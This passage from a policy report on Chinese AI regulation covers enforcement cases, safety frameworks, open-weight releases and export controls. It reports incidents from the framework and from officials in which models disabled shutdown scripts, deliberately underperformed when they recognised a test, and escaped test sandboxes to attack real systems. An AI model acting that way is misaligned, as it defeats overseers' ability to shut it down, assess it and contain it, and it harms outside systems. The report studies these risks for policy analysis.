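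**Alien Chat.** The only criminal case of the four concerns an AI companion app. Its founder is being prosecuted for pornographic content that the AI generated, according to Chambers, which presents the case as a warning to companies that operate without a filing. Unlike a fine or suspension, a criminal case puts an individual at risk of prison. Responsibility is also a harder question here than in the other cases, because a companion chatbot writes each reply for one user, often at that user's request, and prosecutors have to hold the person who ran the service responsible for text they neither wrote nor read.

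A developer who follows that reasoning has a strong motive to filter sexual content heavily, whatever the filing tests require. The same reasoning could in principle apply to a developer whose model wrote a working computer virus or explained how to make a nerve agent, but Chinese authorities have not publicised such a case.

### Which harms the published cases cover

The table sorts the published cases by harm. A single case can appear more than once.

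| Harm | Published cases | Leading model developers named |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Accounts closed over AI-made false stories about the military | None |
| Pornography | Alien Chat; four services whose agents produced sexual content | None |
| Fraud and impersonation | Face-swapping and voice-cloning accounts; false advertising with forged celebrity images | None |
| Harm to minors | Accounts posting disturbing AI cartoons; the same four services | None |
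| Personal data | 35 apps cited for excessive data collection | Zhipu, Moonshot |
| Missing filing or assessment | Shanghai services, Zhejiang face-swapping app, Jiangsu intermediary, Sichuan mini-program | None |
| Missing labels | Tens of thousands of accounts, Sichuan mini-program, three ByteDance services | ByteDance |
| Dangerous capabilities | None | None |

Political content is nearly a second category with no published cases. The account closures penalized users, not AI companies, for stories that hurt soldiers' reputations and military morale, according to OECD's *China Cracks Down on AI-Generated Military Misinformation* (2026). In no published case have regulators punished an AI company because its chatbot said something forbidden about the Party or its leaders, even though officials test for this before launch. Either the tests work well or regulators deal with failures privately,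 perhaps because publishing a case would draw attention to the forbidden answer.

Pornography and harm to minors overlap in the cases against AI products. In September 2026 the CAC listed four services, with their names partly masked, whose agents had sexual content and other material harmful to minors in their cover pictures, profiles or conversations, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Officials could warn, fine or close services that refused to correct the problem, or remove them from app stores. In the main published fraud case, Beijing's market regulator punished the use of AI-forged celebrity images in advertising, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025).

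The personal data cases reached better-known companies. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre found that 35 apps, including the chatbots Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi, had collected more data than users had authorised or their services needed, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). Kimi is made by Moonshot, one of China's leading model developers. The finding was a public rebuke, and the OECD summary mentions no fine.

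The campaigns did not address dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials came closest in July 2026, when the CAC published a notice praising the developer MiniMax for blocking people who tried to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. The CAC described this as good practice and did not say that any rule required it. In the same notice, it praised DeepSeek for screening its training data for samples that could secretly manipulate a model, but this safety measure is aimed at attacks on the model by outsiders.

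The police, who handle cybercrime, have published nothing that bears more closely on AI models. The Ministry of Public Security reported 38,000 administrative cases from its 2026 drive against neglect of duties in network security, data security and personal data protection, and described ten typical ones, according to CCTV News' *短信被利用、人脸信息乱采……公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026). At least nine had nothing to do with AI models. They included leaking databases, a text-message system criminals used to advertise gambling, and a man in Kunming who wrote a script to break into other people's servers.

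Officials may be concerned about dangerous capabilities despite the lack of cases. An agency can only punish a breach of a rule, and the filing standard sets no tests for these capabilities, so a developer whose model could help design a pathogen would not necessarily have broken any filing requirement. There may also have been no serious incident, or the security services may have dealt with one in secret. The published cases show that CAC staff have become good at finding unfiled apps, missing labels and sexual content, all of which an official can see by opening the app. Finding a dangerous capability takes specialist testers who know what to ask, and no published case has needed them.

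### How the campaigns compare with the platform crackdown

The AI campaigns reached far more targets than the platform crackdown but hurt each one far less. Three companies paid almost 30 billion yuan in the crackdown. In its September 2026 notice, the CAC fined neither of the two AI companies. It fined six of the other eight companies and institutions, in cases such as a hacked website and the illegal collection of customers' facial data, but did not publish the amounts. Alibaba's fine in the crackdown was more than 9,000 times the 2 million yuan ceiling.

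The crackdown targeted the largest platforms, whereas in the AI campaigns large companies do much of the enforcing. Huawei now checks for filings and labels before it accepts an AI app in its store, and Douyin, Tencent, Baidu and others search for banned content and delete it. By September 2026 the CAC was praising Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, for stricter review of its output, four months after it had penalised three other ByteDance services. Zhipu was publicly rebuked in May 2025 and received official praise in July 2026.

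This pattern could reflect lenience, because a government that invests in AI companies has reason to spare the strongest ones. Lenience would explain why ByteDance received a warning while the Sichuan mini-program was removed, and why most offenders were not named. It would also fit Beijing's promise of "tolerant and cautious" supervision. The small penalties are weaker evidence because the law caps them, but the CAC could have suspended a ByteDance service for a week and apparently chose not to.

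The other reading is that the leading developers comply before launch. They spent months in testing to get their filing numbers, and a company that has retrained its chatbot until officials accept it is less likely to be caught later over the same content. If filing keeps bad products out of the market, enforcement after launch should fall mainly on companies that never filed. The cases against services fit this reading quite well, since the Shanghai platforms, the Zhejiang app, the Jiangsu intermediary and the Sichuan mini-program had all skipped the security assessment.

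Compliance before launch explains the near-absence of political cases better than lenience does, since Beijing has never shown much tolerance on political matters, even for companies it favours. It does not explain the labelling failures at ByteDance, which had the resources and eight months to comply, or the data collection by Zhipu and Moonshot. In those cases officials found that a leading company had broken a rule and responded mildly, at least in public. The mild response may have been enough, as it was for Alibaba, whose managers accepted SAMR's demands within days. To judge this, outsiders would need to know whether ByteDance's labels improved, and the CAC has not published a follow-up.

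## Loss-of-control risk in Chinese frameworks, standards and the planned AI law

Chinese regulators have published no case against a developer over a dangerous capability, but they have written about such capabilities since 2024. Their main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has issued every September for three years. It covers loss of human control over AI and the use of AI to help with weapons and cyberattacks. Companies have no legal duty to follow it, but officials could make parts of it conditions for filing a public AI service. Officials would need a new rule or law to cover models that companies develop and use only internally. The government has been planning an AI law since 2023.

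### Three versions in three years

TC260 published version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The newsletter post Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens it to a toolbox and a declaration of aims. The framework sorts risks into three groups, which later versions kept. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as reasoning that nobody can inspect. Application risks come from how people use it, such as helping malicious actors learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons. Derivative risks are indirect effects on society, such as job losses and, in the most extreme scenario, an AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control.

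Version 1.0 made developers, service providers and users responsible for safety, according to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025). The state would oversee them, alongside industry self-regulation and public monitoring.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its governing principles. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" on the CAC's website, according to China Daily, and said the aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The framework also lists more than 30 measures for the stages from research to everyday use, including shutdown switches and the ability to return to an earlier version of a model.

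TC260 acknowledged in version 2.0 that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones. It proposed assessing more carefully how security flaws spread from open-source models. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary finds this response unsatisfying but considers the admission a significant development. The research paper *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that TC260 recognises both routes to catastrophe that the paper discusses, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. TC260 also called for consensus-based guidelines on catastrophic risks, but a year later, in version 3.0, it still described them as something to study.

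TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. It developed the framework under the CAC's guidance with research institutes, companies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework treats loss of control as a present concern. It describes models that were ordered to shut down but disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Other models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 credits industry reports for these cases, so they are not evidence that the Chinese government has tested for such behaviour itself.

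In the preface, TC260 goes further and says that AI has begun to speed up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. It asks whether the pace and direction of development might exceed what people can foresee and control.

Version 3.0 also has separate sections on agents, on robots and other physical machines, and on cybersecurity threats. An agent may, for example, hold more permissions than it needs or use a tool that an attacker has tampered with. TC260 says that an agent pursuing a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack another system, and that severe cases could cause large security incidents without warning. Ordinary users can also direct complex attacks in plain language.

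| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An extreme scenario | A governing principle, with shutdown and rollback measures | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown and hiding abilities; concern about self-improving AI |
| Catastrophic misuse | Nuclear and biochemical weapons knowledge | The same danger; a call for guidelines on catastrophic risk | Guidelines on catastrophic risk still under study |
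| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | Their own category and the longest appendix |
| Open models | Little on misuse | Criminals could train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |

Each version describes the risks more specifically than the last, but the measures have developed more slowly. TC260 grades risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. None of the three versions specifies a test result that would oblige a developer to stop training.

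### From guidance to a filing condition

Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in a China Daily interview, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), that version 3.0 is not mandatory but is a benchmark regulators may follow. In the longer Chinese version, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company.

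Turning one of its warnings into a requirement would take several steps. TC260 would first write a practice guide or other technical document telling companies what to do about the risk. The standards authorities could then adopt the content as a national standard. Once the CAC used that standard to judge filings, a company that ignored it would struggle to launch a chatbot, even if the standard were officially only recommended.

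The main standard for generative AI took this route. At the first stage it included a passage on deception, self-replication and weapons, the dangers closest to loss of control, but the drafters cut the passage before it could affect a filing.

In January 2026 TC260 circulated a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications. The drafters included the CAC's data and technology centre, which later helped write version 3.0, as well as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group and ByteDance's cloud business. The companies know the technology, but they also have an interest in avoiding tests that would be expensive or delay a release.

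In early 2025, official plans for AI standards explicitly mentioned frontier risks, meaning dangers from the most advanced models, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. But a standard on emergency response to AI incidents later that year mentioned those risks only briefly, according to issue #23.

The CAC could act faster by using the filing process, because officials could ask about cyberattacks through their unfiltered test accounts without waiting for a new standard. These checks would still cover only services offered to the public.

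Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said there was an urgent need for routine professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Applying this system to dangerous capabilities would give outside testers a regular role, which the filing standard does not.

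### The warnings of 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech describes this as his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically, although he had raised the danger in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. The *Forum* finds no clear sign that Chinese leaders share the international safety community's concern about AI systems whose goals differ from their makers'. Its best clue to what Xi meant is that he distinguished "inherent and secondary risks". These are two of the three categories in TC260's Framework (the third is application risks), so the speech may have drawn on the same expert work.

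On 1 September, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, gave a more detailed warning at a press conference, listing five kinds of AI risk, according to 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang said some advanced models had become much better at finding software vulnerabilities, which made cyberattacks easier and undermined defences based on patching. Wang also said that agents at several technology giants, which Wang did not name, had recently escaped from isolated test environments and attacked real systems outside, so extreme loss of control called for "high vigilance".

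Wang's warning about biology was weaker. Wang said AI lowered the barrier to entry in biology and genetics and might lead people to breach the limits of research ethics, but did not mention biological weapons. China's arms control white paper of late 2025 had flagged the combination of AI with chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but did not cover other AI risks involving weapons or cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

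Wang's fifth risk was "technological hegemony", in which Wang accused certain countries of restricting exports and producing false test reports on AI models to discredit other countries' technology. A regulator that sees foreign test results as propaganda would probably be reluctant to let foreign testers judge Chinese models.

Official opinion about loss of control seems to have changed. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low governance priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. By September 2026 the CAC was calling for vigilance. The two bodies have different jobs, so this may not be a formal reversal, but the incidents Wang described are an obvious reason for greater concern.

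Wang announced no order, mandatory test or penalty for any developer. In the platform crackdown, agencies acted within days or weeks of a signal from the leadership. By early December 2026, more than four months after Xi's speech, they had not announced a comparable action over a dangerous AI capability.

### What the state tests

The state-led benchmark reported in July will not fill the gap if officials build it as planned. On 13 July a research centre under MIIT, the industry ministry, invited companies and experts to help create it. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the centre considered existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a standard platform to help companies comply.

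The benchmark will assess generative AI for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with automated attacks, including one that feeds a model many unusual inputs to see what goes wrong. The centre also wants to reduce false answers, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules.

The new benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, as the filing standard does. The centre has therefore probably adopted the standard's list, which leaves out dangerous capabilities. Jailbreak tests could still help by showing how easily a user could get past a refusal to give dangerous instructions. They would not show how much dangerous knowledge a model contained, or what it might do without a malicious user.

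The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a modest priority also evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The evaluation shows that Chinese institutions can run such tests, but Concordia AI did not report any action by regulators against the developers.

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. According to the list of reports on its *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. These evaluations may inform officials, but developers do not need to pass them before releasing a model.

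### The law that has not arrived

In June 2023 the State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plan, among the bills it was preparing for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. It listed the law again in its 2024 plan. In 2025 it dropped the named law and promised only to advance legislation for the healthy development of AI. Listing a bill commits the government to work on it, but does not mean a finished text exists.

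Chinese data protection law shows how long legislation can take. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) drafted a personal information law in 2005 at the request of a government office. The effort then stalled for years, and the law the legislature passed in 2021 contained little of their text, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) on the planned AI law.

A different CASS team, led by Zhou Hui, published a model AI law in August 2023. It has no official status, but it would go much further than current rules. Its main tool is a "negative list" of AI types that companies could not develop or release without a government permit. Other AI would face lighter treatment. Regulators could therefore intervene before training began, whereas under the filing system they normally see a finished model.

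The draft leaves open the hardest decision, which is how officials would compile the list. They might set thresholds for computing power or dangerous capabilities, or list sensitive uses such as medicine. A list based on uses could miss a general-purpose model whose dangerous abilities nobody intended.

Article 43 of the draft sets extra duties for developers of foundation models, which are large, multipurpose models. They would need an independent body with mostly outside members to publish a yearly report on social responsibility. Two other articles call for human oversight and technical means of keeping AI under human control, including when it operates autonomously. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI sees these provisions as a sign of some agreement between Chinese and international experts about frontier risks. The annual report would expose developers to outside scrutiny but, unlike the permit,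 would not stop a dangerous release.

In 2026 the government returned to legislation, though scholars still disagreed with moving straight to one comprehensive statute. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which excerpts a July interview with two legal scholars, recommends rules for particular sectors first and a national AI law once conditions allow. The immediate priority would be to remove barriers to AI development and fill gaps on data, intellectual property and liability. Over the next three to five years, legislators could give algorithm registration and security assessments a stronger basis in higher-ranking law. Scholars who put development first may favour a statute that strengthens the existing system without adding permits for frontier models.

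In early November officials described a broader plan to write safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment, and to legislate on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), AiSeek's machine-written summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes the plan as among the most comprehensive efforts to address the possibility that AI could escape human control. It lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as likely subjects of the rules. Officials also promised to review the standards regularly and revise outdated provisions.

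They gave no text or timetable. Caixin reported that month that the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, but this too was only an intention. Independent experts had published new draft AI laws by mid-October, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. But the State Council or another body with the right to propose laws must still submit an official bill, and the Standing Committee normally reads a bill three times before voting.

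Standards that cover development would matter most for models that never reach the public, but the Interim Measures exempt those models, and a recommended standard cannot override a departmental rule. If the government wants companies to test models during training, it will have to make the standards mandatory or require such testing in a rule or law. Otherwise, companies could follow the development standards only when they planned a public launch.

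### Open-weight models

Open-weight release is the hardest case for any of these plans, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that Xi urged countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also warned about loss of control in the same speech. The day before the speech, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that briefly put a Chinese company at the top of a popular ranking for coding websites.

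Chinese companies that trailed the American leaders could win users by releasing open-weight models, even without having the best product. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers, adapt it and keep their data private. People used two such models from DeepSeek because they were free, cheap to run and good enough, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

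Beijing also gains influence. Chinese models are now part of software around the world, and people who build on them may think better of China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. The article concludes that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they allowed it. This is a reasonable inference about their overall judgement, but weaker evidence that they had examined the dangers, because a government without reliable tests can also allow a release without knowing how risky it is.

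In version 3.0, TC260 gives arguments for and against open models. It criticises closed models because their makers alone design the safety mechanisms, which outsiders struggle to audit. Open models allow more inspection, but users can remove their safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. According to 华侨网, version 3.0 also prohibits some ways of downloading and using open models. Chinese officials would find these prohibitions difficult to enforce against users in China who run models privately, and they have little means of enforcing them against users abroad.

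Without good measurements, officials could also misjudge which models are dangerous. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a model that passed a badly designed test would spread worldwide, and people could adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design. It expects openness and security to conflict more as Chinese models approach the frontier. It cites a Reuters report, published nine days before Xi's speech, that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, although such restrictions could protect Chinese technology as well as safety.

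The clearest example of a delay over a dangerous capability came from a company. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai, the international name of Zhipu, said it would hold back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

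Z.ai published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability and arranged a safety evaluation with selected security partners before the planned release. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws, and have not set an end date for this requirement, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

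The two-week delay could help security companies learn what the model can do and prepare their defences. The evaluators might also find a flaw serious enough to make Z.ai reconsider. But the safeguards Z.ai strengthened during the delay would lose much of their value once users could modify the weights. The release would have been much safer if the model had lacked the dangerous skill, or if Z.ai had kept the most capable version on its own servers.

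Both reports describe the delay as Z.ai's decision, and neither mentions a regulator's order. The company may have expected official scrutiny after the Commerce Ministry meeting, or it may have acted on its own concerns about hacking. Moonshot has since taken steps against the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, according to a headline in Concordia AI's late-October newsletter. No Chinese safety rule in force that August required Z.ai to test GLM-5.3 for hacking ability, and none would have stopped it from publishing the weights on the first day.

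## National security controls on AI companies and their technology

The CAC and SAMR mostly regulate how technology companies treat users and competitors inside China. The Ministry of Commerce and the NDRC, the state planning agency, focus on AI technology leaving the country. Since 2020 the government has put recommendation algorithms under export control, ordered Meta to undo its purchase of a start-up with Chinese roots, and met leading developers about keeping their strongest models at home. Officials in these cases thought the companies, some of them small, had technology too valuable to lose to foreigners, whereas in the platform crackdown they thought large companies had too much power.

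### The export catalogue and TikTok

The government lists export-controlled technologies in a catalogue, which the Ministry of Commerce revises with the Ministry of Science and Technology. According to CSET, which translated the July 2025 edition, the catalogue has two parts. Nobody may export the technologies in the first part. Companies need a licence to export those in the second, much longer part, under rules set out in other regulations.

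On 28 August 2020 the ministries added "personalised push technology", which uses data to choose what each person sees, according to IT Architects Alliance's *Will TikTok's Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?*. Two weeks earlier President Donald Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and ByteDance was talking to buyers. Experts advised the company to pause the talks until it had completed the licensing procedures.

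After the change, ByteDance could still make a sale, but it needed a licence to include its recommendation algorithm, which was much of what a buyer would be paying for. Officials had changed the rules while a deal was in progress, as the CAC did the next year over Didi's foreign listing.

ByteDance did not sell TikTok's American business in 2020, probably in part because of the export-control catalogue. American courts also blocked Trump's attempt to ban the app, which eased the pressure to sell. In January 2026 ByteDance gave up control of the business to a joint venture, but it kept ownership of the algorithm and licensed it to the venture. Beijing therefore kept the technology under Chinese ownership, apparently without publicly refusing a licence.

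### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks for users. A Beijing company launched it in March 2025 and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the business for $2 billion, and the Ministry of Commerce began investigating the next month, according to Zafar's *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026). In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the purchase.

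According to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), an online news digest, the NDRC relied on three sets of rules. The measures on security review of foreign investment allow the state to make an investor sell what it has bought and restore the situation that existed before the investment. The export catalogue applied because the NDRC treated Manus's core algorithms as restricted technology. The agency also cited rules requiring a security assessment before a company sends certain data abroad.

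The NDRC found that Manus's core technology came from China and that the company processed huge amounts of user data. Two affiliated companies were still in Beijing, and the agency considered their legal separation from the Singapore headquarters incomplete.

The deal might have failed even if Manus had cut all ties with China. The catalogue controls technology that leaves China, so moving the algorithms to Singapore could itself have needed a licence. Officials have investigated Manus and other AI start-ups that moved abroad for possible breaches of export law, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

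That report does not mention whether Meta had carried out the order by July. Meta is an American company, so Beijing had direct power only over the affiliates and staff still in China, although Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Unwinding the purchase would return the shares and the code, but Meta's engineers would still remember anything they had learned from Manus.

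Officials have also started to intervene before deals are made. They told several AI companies, including Moonshot and StepFun, to get approval before accepting American capital, according to Quartz (2026). In June 2026 the government issued broad rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. If a founder gives up on a foreign investor at this stage, there is no published decision, so outsiders may see few cases like Manus even if the controls tighten.

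### The meetings of summer 2026

Reuters reported, citing three anonymous sources, that the Ministry of Commerce led meetings in June and early July 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two of the sources said the participants had discussed both closed and more open models. Officials had not settled the scope, and the limits might cover only future models. The ministry, the NDRC and the three companies did not answer Reuters' questions.

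The evidence for a law against AI theft is thinner. One source said officials had talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, which would apply an existing law in a new way rather than create a separate one. The same source said officials had also raised the possibility of restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

Some Chinese legal experts had proposed a more detailed scheme at a roundtable in May, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Under the proposal, developers of basic open-source tools would complete a simple filing, and more advanced technology would face a security review. Developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or could offer them only in China. The proposal goes much further than the current filing system, which does not keep a model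 off the market for being too capable.

Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and feared that Washington might use it against China. The American government was worried about foreign access, and in June it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos and another model, Fable. It lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos.

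### The October export proposal

Three months later, the Chinese ministries published a proposal much milder than the options in the Reuters report. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry announced plans to add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26.

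The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the proposed export ban would cover AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI-assisted searching for software vulnerabilities would need a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists two more proposed bans, on the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data and on agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

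For restricted AI technology, the rules would depend on how it reached foreign users.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Programming interface, website, app or online software; lightweight versions on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release; computing centre abroad that the Chinese company owns and runs | Automatic licence |
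| Installation on a foreign customer's own servers | Ordinary licence |

Most foreign users would notice no difference, because they reach Chinese models through a website or an API. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that the draft separates access to a service from transfer of the technology behind it. Beijing wants closer oversight of the transfers.

Although the list is only a draft, companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies on the day it appeared, including exports already under way. The duty applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign ownership or control. A start-up in Manus's position would now have to tell the ministry about its buyer before the deal closed. On the registration form, companies mainly give the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the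 expected price, so officials learn little about how dangerous the technology is.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the steps for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster and quoted in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). MiniMax's registration covers some unreleased models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). The state-linked account told AI companies to carry on with their commercial plans "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). Both companies finished within six days, which left officials little time to test any models.

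Public comments closed on 15 November, and registration continues until a final catalogue takes effect.

### Safety or advantage

The draft has a real safety purpose. The ministry's spokesperson said that AI technology for writing malware could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it, and that the government wanted to keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, lists misuse as one of several motives, alongside competition with Washington. The draft would also ban exports of a method for making advanced solar panels. The ministry cites the growing use of solar technology in space and defence, but China also leads the world in solar manufacturing and has an obvious interest in staying ahead.

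The catalogue controls only exports. It would not stop a Chinese company from developing a system that writes malware or supplying it to a customer in China, although other laws might. A government mainly worried about the dangerous capability itself would also need rules on training and domestic use.

As a safety measure, the draft is weakest in its treatment of open release. It would license open releases automatically but check an installation for a single foreign customer more closely, even though an open release spreads a dangerous ability much further because the developer cannot recall published weights. The ban on exporting malware technology might catch the worst cases, but the spokesperson did not explain how officials would distinguish a banned malware tool from a general model that also writes good malware. Officials would have to make that distinction for a model like Z.ai's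 GLM-5.3, which the company held back because of its hacking ability.

The registration rules might still make a stricter policy easier later. Leading developers now declare forthcoming models to officials, who could add questions about dangerous capabilities or stop granting licences automatically. The July meetings suggest that officials have at least considered withholding the strongest models.

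### Travel limits and foreign chips

Government agencies have also begun requiring important AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before they go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The article relies on unnamed sources and describes the limits as a way to protect Chinese technology. The government has published no list of the people affected, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials refuse permission.

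The effect on safety cooperation depends on which trips officials refuse. They could readily approve travel to safety meetings while blocking job interviews in California. But Chinese and foreign researchers often learn about each other's safety work at conferences, and an engineer who needs permission to attend may not bother to ask.

The government also requires new data centres that receive any state money to use Chinese AI chips, two sources told Reuters in a report carried in LexisNexis' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*. Regulators ordered projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel planned purchases, and said they would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Developers had to discard expensive equipment, and American chip controls made it harder to replace.

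It could also make an AI agreement harder to verify. Foreign governments can estimate China's computing power partly from the sales records of companies such as Nvidia, and some proposals for checking limits on training would use security features built into the chips. Neither method works well for a data centre full of Huawei chips unless Beijing or Huawei cooperates.

### Export controls and foreign inspectors

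An international agreement to keep dangerous models from spreading would depend on each government's ability to stop its own companies from exporting them. China already has much of the legal authority to do this. In CSET's translation, the catalogue lists compliance with treaties China has joined among the grounds for restricting an export, so officials could implement a new treaty without creating a new kind of control. The Manus order also suggests that Chinese officials are willing to act against a foreign buyer after a company has moved its headquarters abroad.

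The same controls would hinder foreign inspectors. To check whether a laboratory had trained a model above an agreed limit, an inspector would want to see training records, interview engineers and perhaps examine the model's weights. Much of this information would describe the technology that the catalogue is meant to keep in China. Reading the records in China might not count as an export, but taking copies abroad probably would.

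Foreign testers could still query publicly available Chinese models through programming interfaces, which the draft leaves outside the controls. A laboratory in London, for example, could ask such a model thousands of questions to see whether it helps with cyberattacks. That would reveal nothing about models its developer used only internally, and little about how the public one was trained.

A national security offence for leaking AI technology could harm inspection more than the catalogue. If an engineer at a Chinese company told a foreign safety researcher that a model had resisted shutdown, and included details of the training method, a prosecutor might call it a leak. Without an exception for safety warnings, most engineers would have good reason to keep quiet. Reuters' source did not say whether officials had considered one.

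Officials can make exceptions to the export rules. The October draft offers automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. The ministry also promised easier technology exports between members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, for training, technology sharing and rule-making. It could add an exception for safety inspections, but the government could later withdraw it because the export rules are its own.

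Beijing has objected to a foreign investigation that it had not agreed to. On 19 August 2026 the Ministry of Justice found that the European Union's cross-border methods in an inquiry into JD.com amounted to improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities. The inquiry concerned foreign subsidies, not AI. Beijing negotiated terms before it let American inspectors examine company audit papers in 2022, and a foreign inspector would need similar consent to enter an AI laboratory.

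American controls create the same problem for Chinese inspectors. According to Zafar, the June order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from its strongest models. A similar order would also keep out Chinese inspectors.

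## What Beijing has signed, proposed and refused abroad

The Chinese government has endorsed several international statements that describe the risks of AI in general terms. It has not joined most statements in which governments committed to defining dangerous capabilities or restricting military AI. The one AI treaty its legislature has voted to ratify sets up an organisation in Shanghai and does not limit what anyone may build. Washington has refused some of the same texts, and President Trump opposes global AI rules, so Beijing is not solely responsible for the lack of binding limits.

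### The main texts

The table lists the main texts by date. Company pledges come last because governments are not parties to them.

| Text | Date | Form | China's position | Binding? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
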